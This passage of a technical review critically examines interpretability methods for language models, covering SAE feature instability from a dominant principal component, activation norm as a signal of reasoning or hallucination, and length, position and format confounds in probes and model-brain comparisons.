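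| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 91.6% | 0.9% | 23% | 6% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 2.9% | 0.8% | 26% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.04% | 33% | 6% | 99.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 66.7% | 4.7% | 21% | 87% | 93.5% |

### Why the most important features did not recur

Delisle and Tan measured a feature's importance by setting it to zero and recording how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. They counted a feature as found again if the dictionary from another run contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. In GPT-2, the most important features were found again less often than random ones, the opposite of what one would expect. About 47 of the top 50 had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

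Their explanation is that an SAE can build PC1 in many equally good ways. Suppose PC1 points along v and an activation has a component of size a in that direction. One feature along v could reproduce that component, and so could two features at 80° to v, on opposite sides of it. The sideways parts of the two features cancel, and each feature needs a coefficient of 2.9a because only a small part of it points along v.

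Setting one of these two features to zero breaks the cancellation. The squared error is then about 8.3a², compared with only a² if both are removed. Each feature therefore looks very important on its own. Another training run can produce a pair with a different sideways direction, whose features match neither of the first two.

Delisle and Tan call such features tiles. Each model had between 38 and 106 of them, about 1% of the features in use. To test the explanation, they removed only the sideways part of each top-50 feature and left PC1 intact. In four of the models, this did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole features.

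They also added a penalty on large coefficients to the training objective in GPT-2, which raises the loss of the 80° solution. The share of top-50 features found again rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction error. This supports the idea that the standard objective doesn't determine which solution is learned. The number of partly aligned features also rose, from 65 to about 1,300, and most of them now recurred, so the penalty didn't simply replace the tiles with one feature along PC1.

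The instability also depends on how researchers measure importance. When Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's active values with other active values of the same feature, instead of zero, 83% of the top 50 features recurred in GPT-2 without any repair, but only 27.5% did in Pythia-1.4B.

### Removing PC1 before training

To fix both problems, Delisle and Tan subtracted each activation's PC1 component before training the SAE. They added it back to the SAE's output before passing the result to the model, because the model still needs that component. Subtracting PC1 resembles a general remedy for anisotropy, removing the leading components from all activations.

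Wherever the most important features had recurred less often than average, the share of them that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For existing dictionaries, a simpler fix worked about as well without retraining. Excluding from the ranking any feature whose squared cosine with PC1 was at least 0.01 gave a share of 77.5–96%.

Removing PC1 improved reconstruction a lot only in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the error outside PC1 fell by 34%, compared with 1–5% in the other models. Replacing Qwen's activations with the SAE's output also damaged its predictions 44% less than it did without the removal. Removing PC1 mainly corrected which features ranked highest. Across the whole dictionary, only 44–68% of features recurred, about the same as when PC1 was kept.

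The new rankings were also more useful in a grammar test. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by editing five of its top 50 features. With the original ranking, they never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After they left out the features aligned with PC1, they succeeded in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, the success rate was about 65% with either ranking.

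Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had the lowest PC1 shares of the ten models, and their most important features mostly recurred from the start. The problem also disappeared in the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounted for only 11% of the variance and 96% of the top features recurred.

Several published dictionaries avoid this distortion because of how their developers prepare the activations. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 first scale every activation to the same norm. The error outside PC1 was 1.03 times the total error on the scaled activations, but 10.9 times on the original activations with the same dictionary. For Qwen Scope, a set of dictionaries for Qwen models, the median ratio was almost 99. Its developers had excluded activations with extreme norms during training. Delisle and Tan did the same during testing, which removed about 0.8% of the activations and lowered the ratio in early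 and middle layers to about 1.03.

Leaving out the first token is sometimes enough to remove the distortion. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced PC1's share of the variance from about 97% to 3–4%. It made little difference in Qwen-2.5-7B and Pythia-1.4B, because those models have massive activations at other positions too. The result for Llama also depends on its special start token. When Delisle and Tan left that token out of the input and then dropped the first position, PC1 still held 91% of the variance. Researchers who exclude the first token therefore still need to check the norms of the remaining tokens.

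### What PC1 encodes

In Pythia-1.4B, an activation's PC1 component and its norm had a correlation of more than 0.999. PC1, the main direction of variation, also pointed in nearly the same direction as the average activation, with a cosine of 0.95. A handful of enormous values can produce such a high correlation almost by themselves, so PC1 may not give the norm of every ordinary token precisely.

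The relation to word frequency is less clear. The size of the PC1 component had a rank correlation of about 0.54 with how often a token appears in text. At the first position the correlation was −0.62, so rarer tokens tended to have larger components there. Yet a linear model using PC1 predicted at most 1.4% of the variance in log frequency (R² ≤ 0.014) in all eight models tested. Massive activations may explain why the rank correlations were strong but the linear fit was poor, because a few extreme values can determine a linear fit but have little effect on ranks.

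PC1 predicted position better, with an R² of 0.17–0.26 for the logarithm of a token's position. Delisle and Tan also replaced every PC1 component in Llama-3.1-8B with the overall average, which raised the prediction loss from 2.60 to 4.61. Replacing it with the average for the token's position left the loss at 2.60. Llama therefore needs PC1, but in this test it needed only the part that depends on position. In Qwen-2.5-7B, however, using the position average raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44.

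PC1 dominated the variance but held little of the information that probes are usually used to find. On four text classification tasks, such as identifying the sentiment of a review, linear probes on full activations averaged 79–86% accuracy. Removing PC1 changed this by less than 0.2 percentage points, and probes on PC1 alone reached only 38–40%.

### Norm as a sign of reasoning

Some researchers argue that norm itself carries information. In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) propose it as a measure of how intensively a model is reasoning. They had models answer the same questions with and without written-out reasoning, trained an SAE at each layer, and identified "reasoning features", the features whose average activation rose most when the model wrote out its reasoning.

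The activations of these features and the norms both rose sharply in the last quarter of the layers. Their rank correlation across layers was 0.84 to 0.88 in four models. This is weak evidence of a link with reasoning, because any two quantities that grow with depth will correlate across layers.

The features' activations also depend on norm. Zhang and colleagues prove that when an SAE reconstructs activations well and its features are nearly orthogonal, the squared norm of an activation is approximately the sum of its squared feature activations. Under these conditions, layers with larger norms must have larger feature activations overall, whatever the features represent. Measuring the same correlation for features unrelated to reasoning would provide a useful comparison.

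Their main theorem connects reasoning features to norm more directly, but it makes the strong assumption that the average activation of a reasoned answer is a base vector plus a reasoning vector nearly at right angles to it. Adding any such vector increases the norm. For example, a base of norm 10 and an addition of norm 5 give a total norm of about 11.2, whether the addition represents reasoning, a writing style or a later position in the text. So we can't use the theorem to determine which of these caused an increase.

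Zhang and colleagues also compared norms within a layer, which rules out depth as an explanation. Norms were consistently higher when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, both across the layers of Qwen3-4B and from token to token at layer 34 of Qwen3-8B. But the two kinds of answer use different words, even though they respond to the same question. The researchers found that words such as "if" and "but", which written-out reasoning uses more often, tend to have high norms in late layers. Direct answers are also shorter, so the average covers different positions. Comparing the same word at the same position in both kinds of answer would control for both differences.

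In an intervention experiment, Zhang and colleagues shrank activations with unusually large norms to a tenth of their size in the last quarter of the layers. Accuracy on reasoning problems fell much more than when they shrank the same number of randomly chosen activations, so the model evidently depends on high-norm activations. This doesn't establish that it depends on them because of reasoning, since the intervention removes more from larger vectors. Shrinking to a tenth removes 900 from a norm of 1,000 but only 90 from a norm of 100. Delisle and Tan's results also show that a model can depend heavily on a large component that carries mostly positional information.

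One of their applications is to choose between several answers to the same question by picking the one with the highest total norm, summed over all output tokens and all layers from a third of the way through the model onwards. The total isn't divided by the number of tokens, so it can favour long answers even when their norms are lower. For example, a 1,200-token answer with an average norm of 90 scores 108,000 per layer, while a 1,000-token answer with an average norm of 100 scores 100,000. The same problem affects the finding that total norm per answer is higher on difficult benchmarks, where models tend to write more.

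Zhang and colleagues report that this method and two others based on norm improved accuracy by a relative 4.5% on average. This is evidence that norm can help choose answers or decide where to use extra computation. They caution that norm also varies with the subject and difficulty of the task and isn't a complete measure of reasoning.

Their explanation of why norms rise also fits poorly with their data. They suggest that critical tokens need a sharper separation between the right next word and the alternatives, which requires a larger norm. That separation would make the model's output more certain, but larger norms went with less certain outputs, with rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.67 in the last quarter of the layers.

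### Concepts that a probe cannot read from norm

Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether norm contains information about truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity. For each of seven models and four datasets, they trained one linear probe on the raw activations, one on the activations scaled to norm 1, and one on the norm alone.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the raw probe classified the sentiment of film review sentences with 92.5% accuracy, the scaled probe with 92.4% and the norm-only probe with 53.4%. Scaling changed accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points across the 28 combinations of model and dataset. The norm-only probes ranged from 45% to 58% and averaged 52%, close to chance.

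The scaled probe's good performance is weaker evidence than it looks, because scaling doesn't necessarily remove all information about norm. Suppose every activation has the value 50 in one coordinate, while the rest of the activation has norm 10 in one class and 20 in the other. After scaling, that coordinate is 0.98 in the first class and 0.93 in the second, so a linear probe could still recover the difference in norm. The norm-only probe's failure is more informative, because that probe received the norm directly.

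A linear probe trained only on the norm can separate two classes when one tends to have higher norms, but it would fail if one class had both the highest and the lowest. The norm may also carry a small signal for truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, all seven norm-only probes scored above 50%, with an average of 54%.

Aparin and Gaintseva report no control for word identity or frequency in these probes. A sentiment probe could reach 92% accuracy by detecting words such as "brilliant" and "dull", so the high accuracy doesn't show that the model represents sentiment more abstractly. The missing control matters less for comparing norm with direction, because all three probes classified the same examples. Word frequency could hide a norm signal only if it shifted norms the opposite way from the concept and by about the same amount.

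Norms varied far more across all prompt tokens than across last tokens, mainly because of the first few positions. A study that pools all tokens could therefore find a norm difference between short and long prompts even if last-token norms were the same.

These findings don't directly contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, because sentiment and truthfulness are properties of a text, while reasoning intensity is supposed to change from token to token. But the probe results are evidence against treating norm as a general sign of what a model represents.

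Norm can also affect a model's behaviour without encoding a concept. Aparin and Gaintseva changed activations to point more towards a concept, a technique called steering, and varied the norm separately. With strong steering, a 20% larger norm almost halved the increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, but perplexity was still 84 times its normal value. Steering success changed by at most 2.5 percentage points across the norms tested. The researchers suggest that a larger norm leaves more room for other information, but the experiment doesn't test this.

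### Hallucination and rare words

In *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, Korun (2026) looked for a norm signal in GPT-2's errors, using three groups of 15 prompts. The first group gave almost no context, such as "The". The second was ambiguous, for example about whether "bank" meant a financial institution or the side of a river. The third combined technical terms that GPT-2 had almost certainly never seen together. GPT-2 continued each prompt for 60 tokens, and Korun repeated the procedure 20 times.

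Korun first looked up each generated token's static embedding, the fixed vector GPT-2 assigns to a token before taking context into account. These embeddings had an average norm of 3.22 after technical prompts and 3.11 after the other two kinds of prompt. The difference between technical and ambiguous prompts was statistically significant in 18 of 20 runs, and in 14 after correcting for multiple comparisons. Scores based on cosine didn't reliably separate any of the three kinds of prompt.

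A token's static embedding is the same wherever the token appears, so the entire difference comes from which words GPT-2 wrote. It doesn't measure the model's internal state as it wrote them. Korun attributes the difference to rarer vocabulary, which is plausible for continuations of a prompt about "xenoplasmic refractometry".

In the last layer, where activations do depend on context, the difference reversed. The average norm was 237 for the technical prompts, 244 for the ambiguous ones and 246 for those with little context. The technical prompts had the lowest norm in 19 of 20 runs, but they differed significantly from each of the other groups in only three or four runs. Korun interprets the lower norm as lower confidence.

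Rare words are a competing explanation here too, as Korun acknowledges, because the technical prompts contain rare or invented terms. Position is another, because Korun didn't match the prompts for length. The technical prompts are much longer in tokens than a prompt such as "The", so their continuations start at later positions. For the one-word prompt, the first activation measured is at the first position, where norms can be abnormal. Korun also didn't check whether the continuations contained the intended type of hallucination, or any hallucination.

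### Counting tokens as independent evidence

Korun's most widely applicable result concerns statistics. Each group had 15 prompts but 900 generated tokens. Tokens from the same continuation resemble each other, so treating all 900 as independent exaggerates the amount of evidence. If m is the number of tokens per prompt and κ is the correlation between two tokens from the same prompt, the effective number is

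n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)κ)

With 60 tokens per prompt, 900 tokens provide as much evidence as about 130 independent ones if the correlation is only 0.1, and about 30 if it is 0.5.

Korun compared tests on individual tokens with tests on one average per prompt. The token-level tests reached significance 4 to 16 times as often, though this ratio doesn't measure how large the differences were. In the most extreme case, a cosine score differed significantly between ambiguous and technical prompts in 80% of runs with token-level tests, but in only 5% with prompt-level tests, the rate expected by chance.

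Korun goes too far in concluding that the cosine differences are "non-effects". With 15 prompts per group, a test can easily miss a moderate difference, as Korun argues about the norm.

The 20 runs have a similar limitation because they all use the same 45 prompts. They show only that the norm difference is stable when GPT-2 writes new continuations. If the 15 technical prompts produced low norms for an unrelated reason, such as their length, nearly every run would show the same difference. Ruling this out would require new prompts, with similar token counts and word frequencies in all three groups.

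## How do text length and token position get into the activations themselves?

Averaging and massive activations can make a score depend on token count even if the model doesn't use length. A model's activations also encode how much text has gone by, which the model needs to predict where a line breaks, when a string closes or how soon an answer ends. A probe for truth or deception can pick up this information whenever the two classes differ in length.

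### Counting the characters in a line

Many documents in a model's training data, such as email archives and court rulings, have a maximum line width. To predict the next line break, a model has to compare the space left on the line with the length of the next word. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They broke ordinary prose into lines at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

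A linear probe on activations after layer 1 predicted the number of characters since the last line break with an R² of 0.985. But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six principal components captured 95% of their variance. Their explanation is that fitting 150 counts on a straight line would require either very large norms at the far end or gaps so small that noise would blur neighbouring counts together. A curve keeps the norms similar and still separates them.

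The count therefore changes an activation's direction, so it affects cosine similarity, and scaling to norm 1 doesn't remove the effect. The cosine between two of these averages falls as their counts move apart, becomes negative, and then turns positive again. A correction that assumes length has a linear effect would miss part of this.

The model stores the widths of earlier lines on a similar curve at the line breaks. Some attention heads (the separate units that make up a layer's attention) rotate one curve onto the other with a small offset, so that a count of 45 might line up with a width of 50. These heads attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Several heads with different offsets together estimate the remaining space more precisely than one could. Near the end of the model, the remaining space and the length of the next word vary along almost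 perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

The high R² shows only that a probe can decode the count. Two interventions showed that the model also uses the count. Removing the main directions of the curve in an early layer had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, replacing the count component with its average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

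The model computes the character count from a token count. Heads in the first layer estimate how many tokens have followed the previous line break, multiply this by about four characters per token, and correct for unusually long or short tokens.

### Counting down to a target length

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct can write a sentence with a given number of words and a given last word. When the target length is below 11 words, it almost always hits it exactly. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, used activation patching to find where the model holds the target length. For example, they might copy the activation at the token "-word" from a prompt for a 6-word sentence ending in "telescope" and insert it into a run with a prompt for 10 words. After this kind of swap, the model gave "telescope" a much higher score at the sixth word. The swap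 worked from about layer 4 to layer 18 and had almost no effect in later layers.

The model also stores lengths that the prompt doesn't state. Dunefsky and colleagues gave it two random strings of equal length, between 30 and 50 characters, followed by a third. They replaced the activations at the closing delimiters of the first two strings with activations from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at roughly the length of the shorter strings.

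Both patching results are causal, but the evidence that different tasks share one format for length is observational. It comes from matching lengths in one kind of prompt to lengths in another by cosine similarity, with an r² of 0.93 to 0.97. The curves also resemble those in Claude.

The activation at a closing delimiter can therefore encode the length of the preceding text, and last-token pooling often uses such a token. Ending every text with a full stop, as Haim and McNamee did, gives them all the same final token but may leave differences due to length.

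### How much of the answer is left

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes to predict how many more tokens a model would write. They used seven datasets and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One probe used the last activation of the prompt to predict the total length of the answer. The other predicted the remaining length at every token of the answer.

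These are the average errors during generation for Llama-3.1-8B, in tokens:

| Dataset | Always guessing the median | Counting down from the prompt probe's estimate | Probe at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70 | 44 | 37 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 151 | 123 | 110 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 172 | 123 | 124 |
| OpenThoughts (long reasoning) | 188 | 129 | 131 |
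| TriviaQA (short factual questions) | 61 | 61 | 50 |

The countdown is the more informative baseline because, unlike the median, it uses the token's position. The probe at every token beat the median in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, but it beat the countdown by more than one token in only 13. In those 13, the model's activations during the answer contained information about the answer's length that the prompt probe had not picked up.

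Answer length could confound a comparison of right and wrong answers even when the activations are taken before the model starts to answer. On GSM8K, a probe on the last prompt activation predicted Llama's answer length with an error of 42 tokens, compared with 59 when always guessing the median. If wrong answers tend to be longer, a probe on prompt activations could separate them from right ones by expected length. The length and wording of the prompt gave about half of the improvement over the median, so some of this signal may reflect the type of question.

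The probes' performance depended partly on their training data. Probes trained on natural-language datasets beat the median of a different dataset in 29 of 44 cases, while probes trained on simple counting tasks did so in only 2 of 28.

Merzouk and colleagues also added the probe's direction to Llama's activations at layer 24 while the model solved GSM8K problems. Average answer length ranged from 155 to 283 tokens depending on the sign and strength of the addition, compared with 227 without it. This shows that adding the direction changes answer length, but not that the model normally uses the direction. They did not compare the effect with that of random directions, and the effect at two earlier layers was erratic.

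In Qwen3-4B, the probe's prediction of the remaining length jumped by 73 tokens on average when the model wrote "Wait". The model may have had more work ahead after finding a mistake, or, as Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge, the probe may simply give a high weight to that word.

### Individual units that follow length

Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, looked for length information in individual coordinates, which they call hidden units. They also trained a small nonlinear network on activations from models summarising sentences, to predict each generated token's position from its activation. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the second layer's attention output gave an R² of 0.95 to 0.99, depending on the prompt.

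This target is the number of tokens written so far, so the R² measures information about position, not about the planned length of the summary. Because the network is nonlinear, the R² also doesn't show that a linear probe could do as well.

Moon and colleagues' intervention is stronger evidence about length. They multiplied the most predictive units by negative or positive factors throughout generation. When prompts specified the length in detail, negative factors made summaries longer and positive factors made them shorter. With less specific prompts, positive factors didn't shorten them. Scaling the least predictive units had little effect, so the changes depended on which units were scaled.

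Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *LARFT* that models lack an internal representation of length, citing how badly models follow length instructions. They trained four models to count the words in their own output and rewarded them for hitting the target length, which improved scores on three length benchmarks by an average of 21 points. But their targets went up to 4,000 words, while Dunefsky and colleagues studied short sentences and strings. Models could also control long outputs poorly and still have rough information about length in their activations, which is enough to confound a probe.

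### Do activations straighten as the context grows?

If activations encode position, a geometric measure can drift along a text even when the model has learned nothing new from it. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, studied one such measure in Gemma-2-27B. They treated the activations of successive tokens as points on a path. If x_k is the activation of token k, the step to the next token is v_k = x_{k+1} − x_k, and the curvature at that point is the angle between two successive steps:

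c_k = arccos( (v_{k+1} · v_k) / (‖v_{k+1}‖ ‖v_k‖) )

An angle of 0° means the path is straight. Unrelated random points in a high-dimensional space give about 120°, because the middle point is added in one step and subtracted in the other. Hosseini and colleagues averaged the angles over a sequence and defined straightening as the average in the first layer minus the average in a later one.

This measure avoids two of the problems with mean-pooled cosine. A vector shared by all activations cancels in the subtraction, and averaging over more angles reduces noise without biasing the result. The measure can still vary with position if the activations do.

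Straightening in natural passages peaked in layers 15 to 25. It diminished when the researchers shuffled the tokens, even though the shuffled passages had the same tokens and range of positions. Position alone therefore can't account for the straightening in natural passages.

The evidence that straightening grows with context comes from a different task. Hosseini and colleagues placed 36 common words on a 6 × 6 grid and gave the model random walks between neighbouring words, up to 1,024 tokens long. They measured straightening on a new five-word walk, inserted among either the first or the last 64 tokens. When the new walk came late, the model predicted valid neighbours much better and the activation path was 0.75 standard deviations straighter.

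This comparison changes both position and how much the model could learn, and repeating the context didn't separate the two. When the five-word walk had already appeared once near the start, straightening was the same as in the ordinary long context. That is evidence against simple copying as the explanation, but the second walk still came late in the context. The same applies to a harder version of the task, where straightening also rose for transitions the model had never seen and had to infer.

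Across five context lengths, straightening correlated at 0.99 with the model's score for valid neighbours. Both rise with context length, so position could also produce much of this correlation.

The best evidence against a pure position effect comes from tasks in which only part of the path became straighter. Hosseini and colleagues gave the model eight worked examples, such as countries with their capitals, followed by a test question. The path through the fixed formatting between question and answer became straighter with each example. The straightness of the path through the answers didn't change, and the path through the questions became less straight after the first example. Every part of an example moves to later positions as more examples precede it, so position alone should have straightened all three paths. Position may still have contributed to the increase in the grid task. Putting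 the same five words at the same late position after a shuffled walk would test this.

### Separating position from content

Sun and Hsieh (2024), in *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?*, used a design of this kind. They kept the final tokens of a long text and their positions fixed, and shuffled the text before them. Any change in the final activations then came from the order of the earlier tokens. Other designs hold different things constant:

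| Design | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| A passage after unrelated text of varying length | The passage | Its position, the number of earlier tokens and their content |
| A passage after an intact or shuffled prefix | The passage, its position and the tokens in the prefix | The order of the prefix |
| Shuffling the passage itself | Its tokens and token count | Word order and meaning |
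| A passage after padding that attention ignores | Everything the model can attend to | The position numbers only |

A researcher who uses unrelated text as filler should try many different fillers, so that the effects of their content average out. If a score changes with the filler's length but not with its content, position is the likely cause.

The effect of padding depends on how a model encodes position. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position number, so moving a passage from position 1 to position 500 changes its activations directly. Many newer models use rotary position embeddings, which encode the distance between two tokens. Shifting the whole passage leaves these distances unchanged, so padding that the model ignores should have no effect. Such models can still encode position, because a later token has more tokens before it and is farther from the first one. Detecting this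 requires adding text that the model can attend to.

Shuffling the prefix more thoroughly also raised the average cosine between unrelated final activations in every model Sun and Hsieh tested. They therefore subtracted this average separately for each condition, as Ethayarajh did for single words.

### Matching models to brains

Position and length have also affected research that compares language models with human brains. Researchers record brain activity while people read or listen to a text, give a model the same text, and fit a regression that predicts the recordings from the model's activations. The regression's accuracy on held-out data is the model's brain score. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues reported that GPT2-XL explained all of the explainable variation in one dataset, and that even untrained models scored surprisingly well. They took the untrained scores as a sign that the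 transformer architecture itself may make computations more brain-like.

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the three datasets behind these claims. In the main dataset, participants read passages of three or four sentences in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through blood flow. The scanner took one scan after each sentence.

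Schrimpf and colleagues split the data at random, so sentences from one passage could land in both the training set and the test set. Brain signals change slowly, which makes neighbouring scans similar whatever the sentences mean. To measure the effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a baseline with no language in it, which gave similar vectors to neighbouring sentences in a passage and perpendicular vectors to sentences from different passages. With random splits, this baseline outscored GPT2-XL and accounted for 82% and 63% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the dataset's two experiments. When they held out whole passages instead, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers almost reversed.

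They then asked how much of the remaining score simple features could explain:

share = 1 − (R²_both − R²_simple) / R²_model

In the first experiment, sentence length and position alone had an R² of 0.015, GPT2-XL alone had 0.032, and the two together had 0.034. Length and position therefore accounted for about 39% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. For untrained GPT2-XL, they accounted for 98% in the first experiment and 100% in the second.

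An untrained model can encode text length because of its architecture. Feghhi and colleagues summed the activations of all tokens in a sentence. A nonlinear function in the first layer gives every token's activation a slightly positive average, so the sum grows with the number of tokens. If each token contributes 0.1 to a coordinate, ten tokens give 1 and twenty give 2. GPT-2's position vectors add information about position, making the activations of sentences at the same place in a passage similar even when the vectors are random.

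For the trained model, the explained share rose as the researchers added features:

| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| Plus a fixed vector for each word | 81% | 90% |
| Plus word senses in context | 86% | 93% |
| Plus sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

Only the first row concerns length and position. Fixed word vectors carry meaning, so the 81–90% doesn't show that the match comes only from nuisance variables, though it leaves little for the processing of words in context to explain. The formula also assigns to the simple features all variance that both they and the model could explain. If longer sentences tend to express more complex ideas, for example, the part of complexity's effect that length can predict is counted as an effect of length.

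The same group (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to more than 40 models in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. In all three datasets, position and word rate accounted for over 98% of the untrained GPT2-XL's match to the brain data. Position and word rate, combined with fixed word vectors where these helped, accounted for over 80% of the trained model's match. Among models that process words in context, better next-word prediction was no longer associated with a higher brain score once the train-test splits kept passages, sentences and stories whole.

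Pooling also affected the ranking of models. On the passage dataset, left-to-right models significantly outscored bidirectional models in 51% of comparisons with last-token pooling, but in fewer than 10% with mean or sum pooling.

Whole-passage splits could be too strict, because they may force the regression to generalise to new topics. Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, saw brain scores fall from about 0.35 to 0.10 when they split by passage, and could not tell whether slow brain signals or new topics caused the drop. Hadidi and colleagues reply that the dataset has several passages on each topic, so they could train on some passages about a topic and test on others.

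Defenders of the wider field accept much of this criticism. A reviewer of an earlier draft, in *Open reviews* (2025), called the group "unequivocally correct" about certain methodological errors, but objected to generalising from them. The three datasets had only 5 to 10 participants each and used unusual, mostly simple texts. The link between next-word prediction and brain scores had appeared in much larger studies, including one with 100 fMRI participants, and many fMRI studies had controlled for word rate since 2016. The published paper limits its conclusions to the three datasets and reports that only one of 28 studies on other datasets used random splits. It adds that few studies have controlled for position, and that the brain may respond to position as it builds the meaning of a sentence, in which case removing position would also remove part of the real match.

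Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, tested three other datasets and concluded that controls such as time-shifted or random features could explain all 146 combined results. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only 35 of the 414 prediction tests had a positive raw score, whereas models usually predict brain recordings above chance. The pipeline detected simple signals such as word onsets, but it may have been too insensitive to find subtler ones.

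Brain scores can also be high for reasons unrelated to length or position. In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) raised a model's similarity to fMRI responses from 0.10 to 0.34 by training it to match them. The similarity still reached 0.31 with targets in which Rahbar had destroyed the correspondence with the brain. For n sentences and a target that varies along k independent directions, a shuffled target scores about k/n against the real one. With 400 sentences and 100 directions, the baseline is about 0.25 instead of zero.

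## When a probe separates two classes, is it reading the concept or the format?

Texts that differ in length usually also differ in layout, vocabulary and phrasing, which together make up their format. If all the examples of a concept share a format, a probe can reach high accuracy by detecting the format alone. Researchers have found this problem in probes for types of reasoning, test situations, harmful requests and deception.

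### Three kinds of reasoning from three benchmarks

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model represents three kinds of reasoning differently. Deduction draws conclusions that must follow from the premises, induction generalises from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems from each of three benchmarks and labelled each problem according to its benchmark.

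| Benchmark | Label | Format | Qwen's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | Deductive | Passage and question, four options | 73.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | Inductive | Science question, four options | 93.6% |
| αNLI | Abductive | Two observations, two possible explanations | 91.2% |

Linear probes were trained at every layer to predict the label from the activation of the last prompt token. Their accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32 of 40. A second probe, trained to predict the benchmark, necessarily also reached 100%, because benchmark and label are the same variable.

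Sahoo and colleagues tested whether format explained the result by residualising the activations. They predicted each activation from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's answer, then subtracted the prediction. A probe trained on these residuals was about 33.5% accurate, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that the separation came entirely from format.

### Why accuracy had to fall to chance

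Residualising on the benchmark means subtracting each benchmark's average activation from the activations of its problems. Suppose each type of reasoning comes from its own benchmark, and one coordinate measures only the type of reasoning. It is 9 and 11 for two deductive problems, 4 and 6 for two inductive ones, and −1 and 1 for two abductive ones. The averages are 10, 5 and 0, and subtracting them leaves −1 and 1 in every class. A probe can no longer use this coordinate to tell the classes apart, even though it had nothing to do with format.

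The same happens with any set of activations. Sahoo and colleagues used logistic regression, which starts from zero weights and changes those of class k in proportion to

n_k (r̄_k − r̄)

where n_k is the number of problems in the class, r̄_k is their average residual and r̄ is the average over all problems. After the subtraction both averages are zero, so the weights stay at zero and the best probe ignores the activations. (Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which subtracts slightly less than the full average, so accuracy needn't be exactly at chance.) The 33.5% therefore isn't evidence that the probe was detecting format, because a perfect representation of reasoning type would have given the same figure.

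In a more informative test, Sahoo and colleagues kept only the two benchmarks with four options. The probe still separated them almost perfectly, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation. But these benchmarks also differ in subject, vocabulary and prompt length, since LogiQA problems come with a passage. They controlled for answer length but not prompt length, which is the more obvious concern because the activation is taken at the end of the prompt.

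They also report that the number of options alone predicts the label with 33.3% accuracy, which looks like a mistake. The accuracy should be 66.7%, because every two-option problem is labelled abduction, which gives 250 correct predictions, and choosing either of the other labels for all the four-option problems gives another 250.

Sahoo and colleagues' best argument that the probe follows the benchmark relies on the labels being imperfect. Some ARC questions probably require deduction, so a probe for reasoning type should group them with LogiQA, but this probe's predictions matched the benchmark every time. The strength of this argument depends on how many problems are mislabeled, which the study didn't measure. The activations could also encode reasoning type along a direction that the probe didn't need.

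They acknowledge that removing the benchmark may have removed genuine signal, and they leave removing only option count and answer length for future work.

### Answers and steering

Sahoo and colleagues also looked for differences in how the model reasoned. Using last-layer activations, they computed the cosine similarity between each written answer and a description of each kind of reasoning, then assigned the answer to the closest description. The assigned description matched the label in 42.5% of cases, which they interpret as evidence that the model reasons in a largely uniform way. But with 750 answers, chance would rarely produce more than about 37%, so the answers differed somewhat between benchmarks. The low agreement could also be due to the measure, since random activations in the related Qwen3-8B have a cosine similarity close to 1 with each other.

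In the steering test, the model solved 40.0% of problems it had previously got wrong when the difference between two class centroids was added to its activations at layer 32. With 20 random directions of the same size, it solved an average of 31.7%. Five of the random directions did at least as well as the centroid difference, so p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286.

This test had little chance of finding an effect. It used at most 15 problems, and at that size the gap between 40.0% and 31.7% is about one problem. Even if the centroid difference had beaten all 20 random directions, p would have been 1/21, or 0.048.

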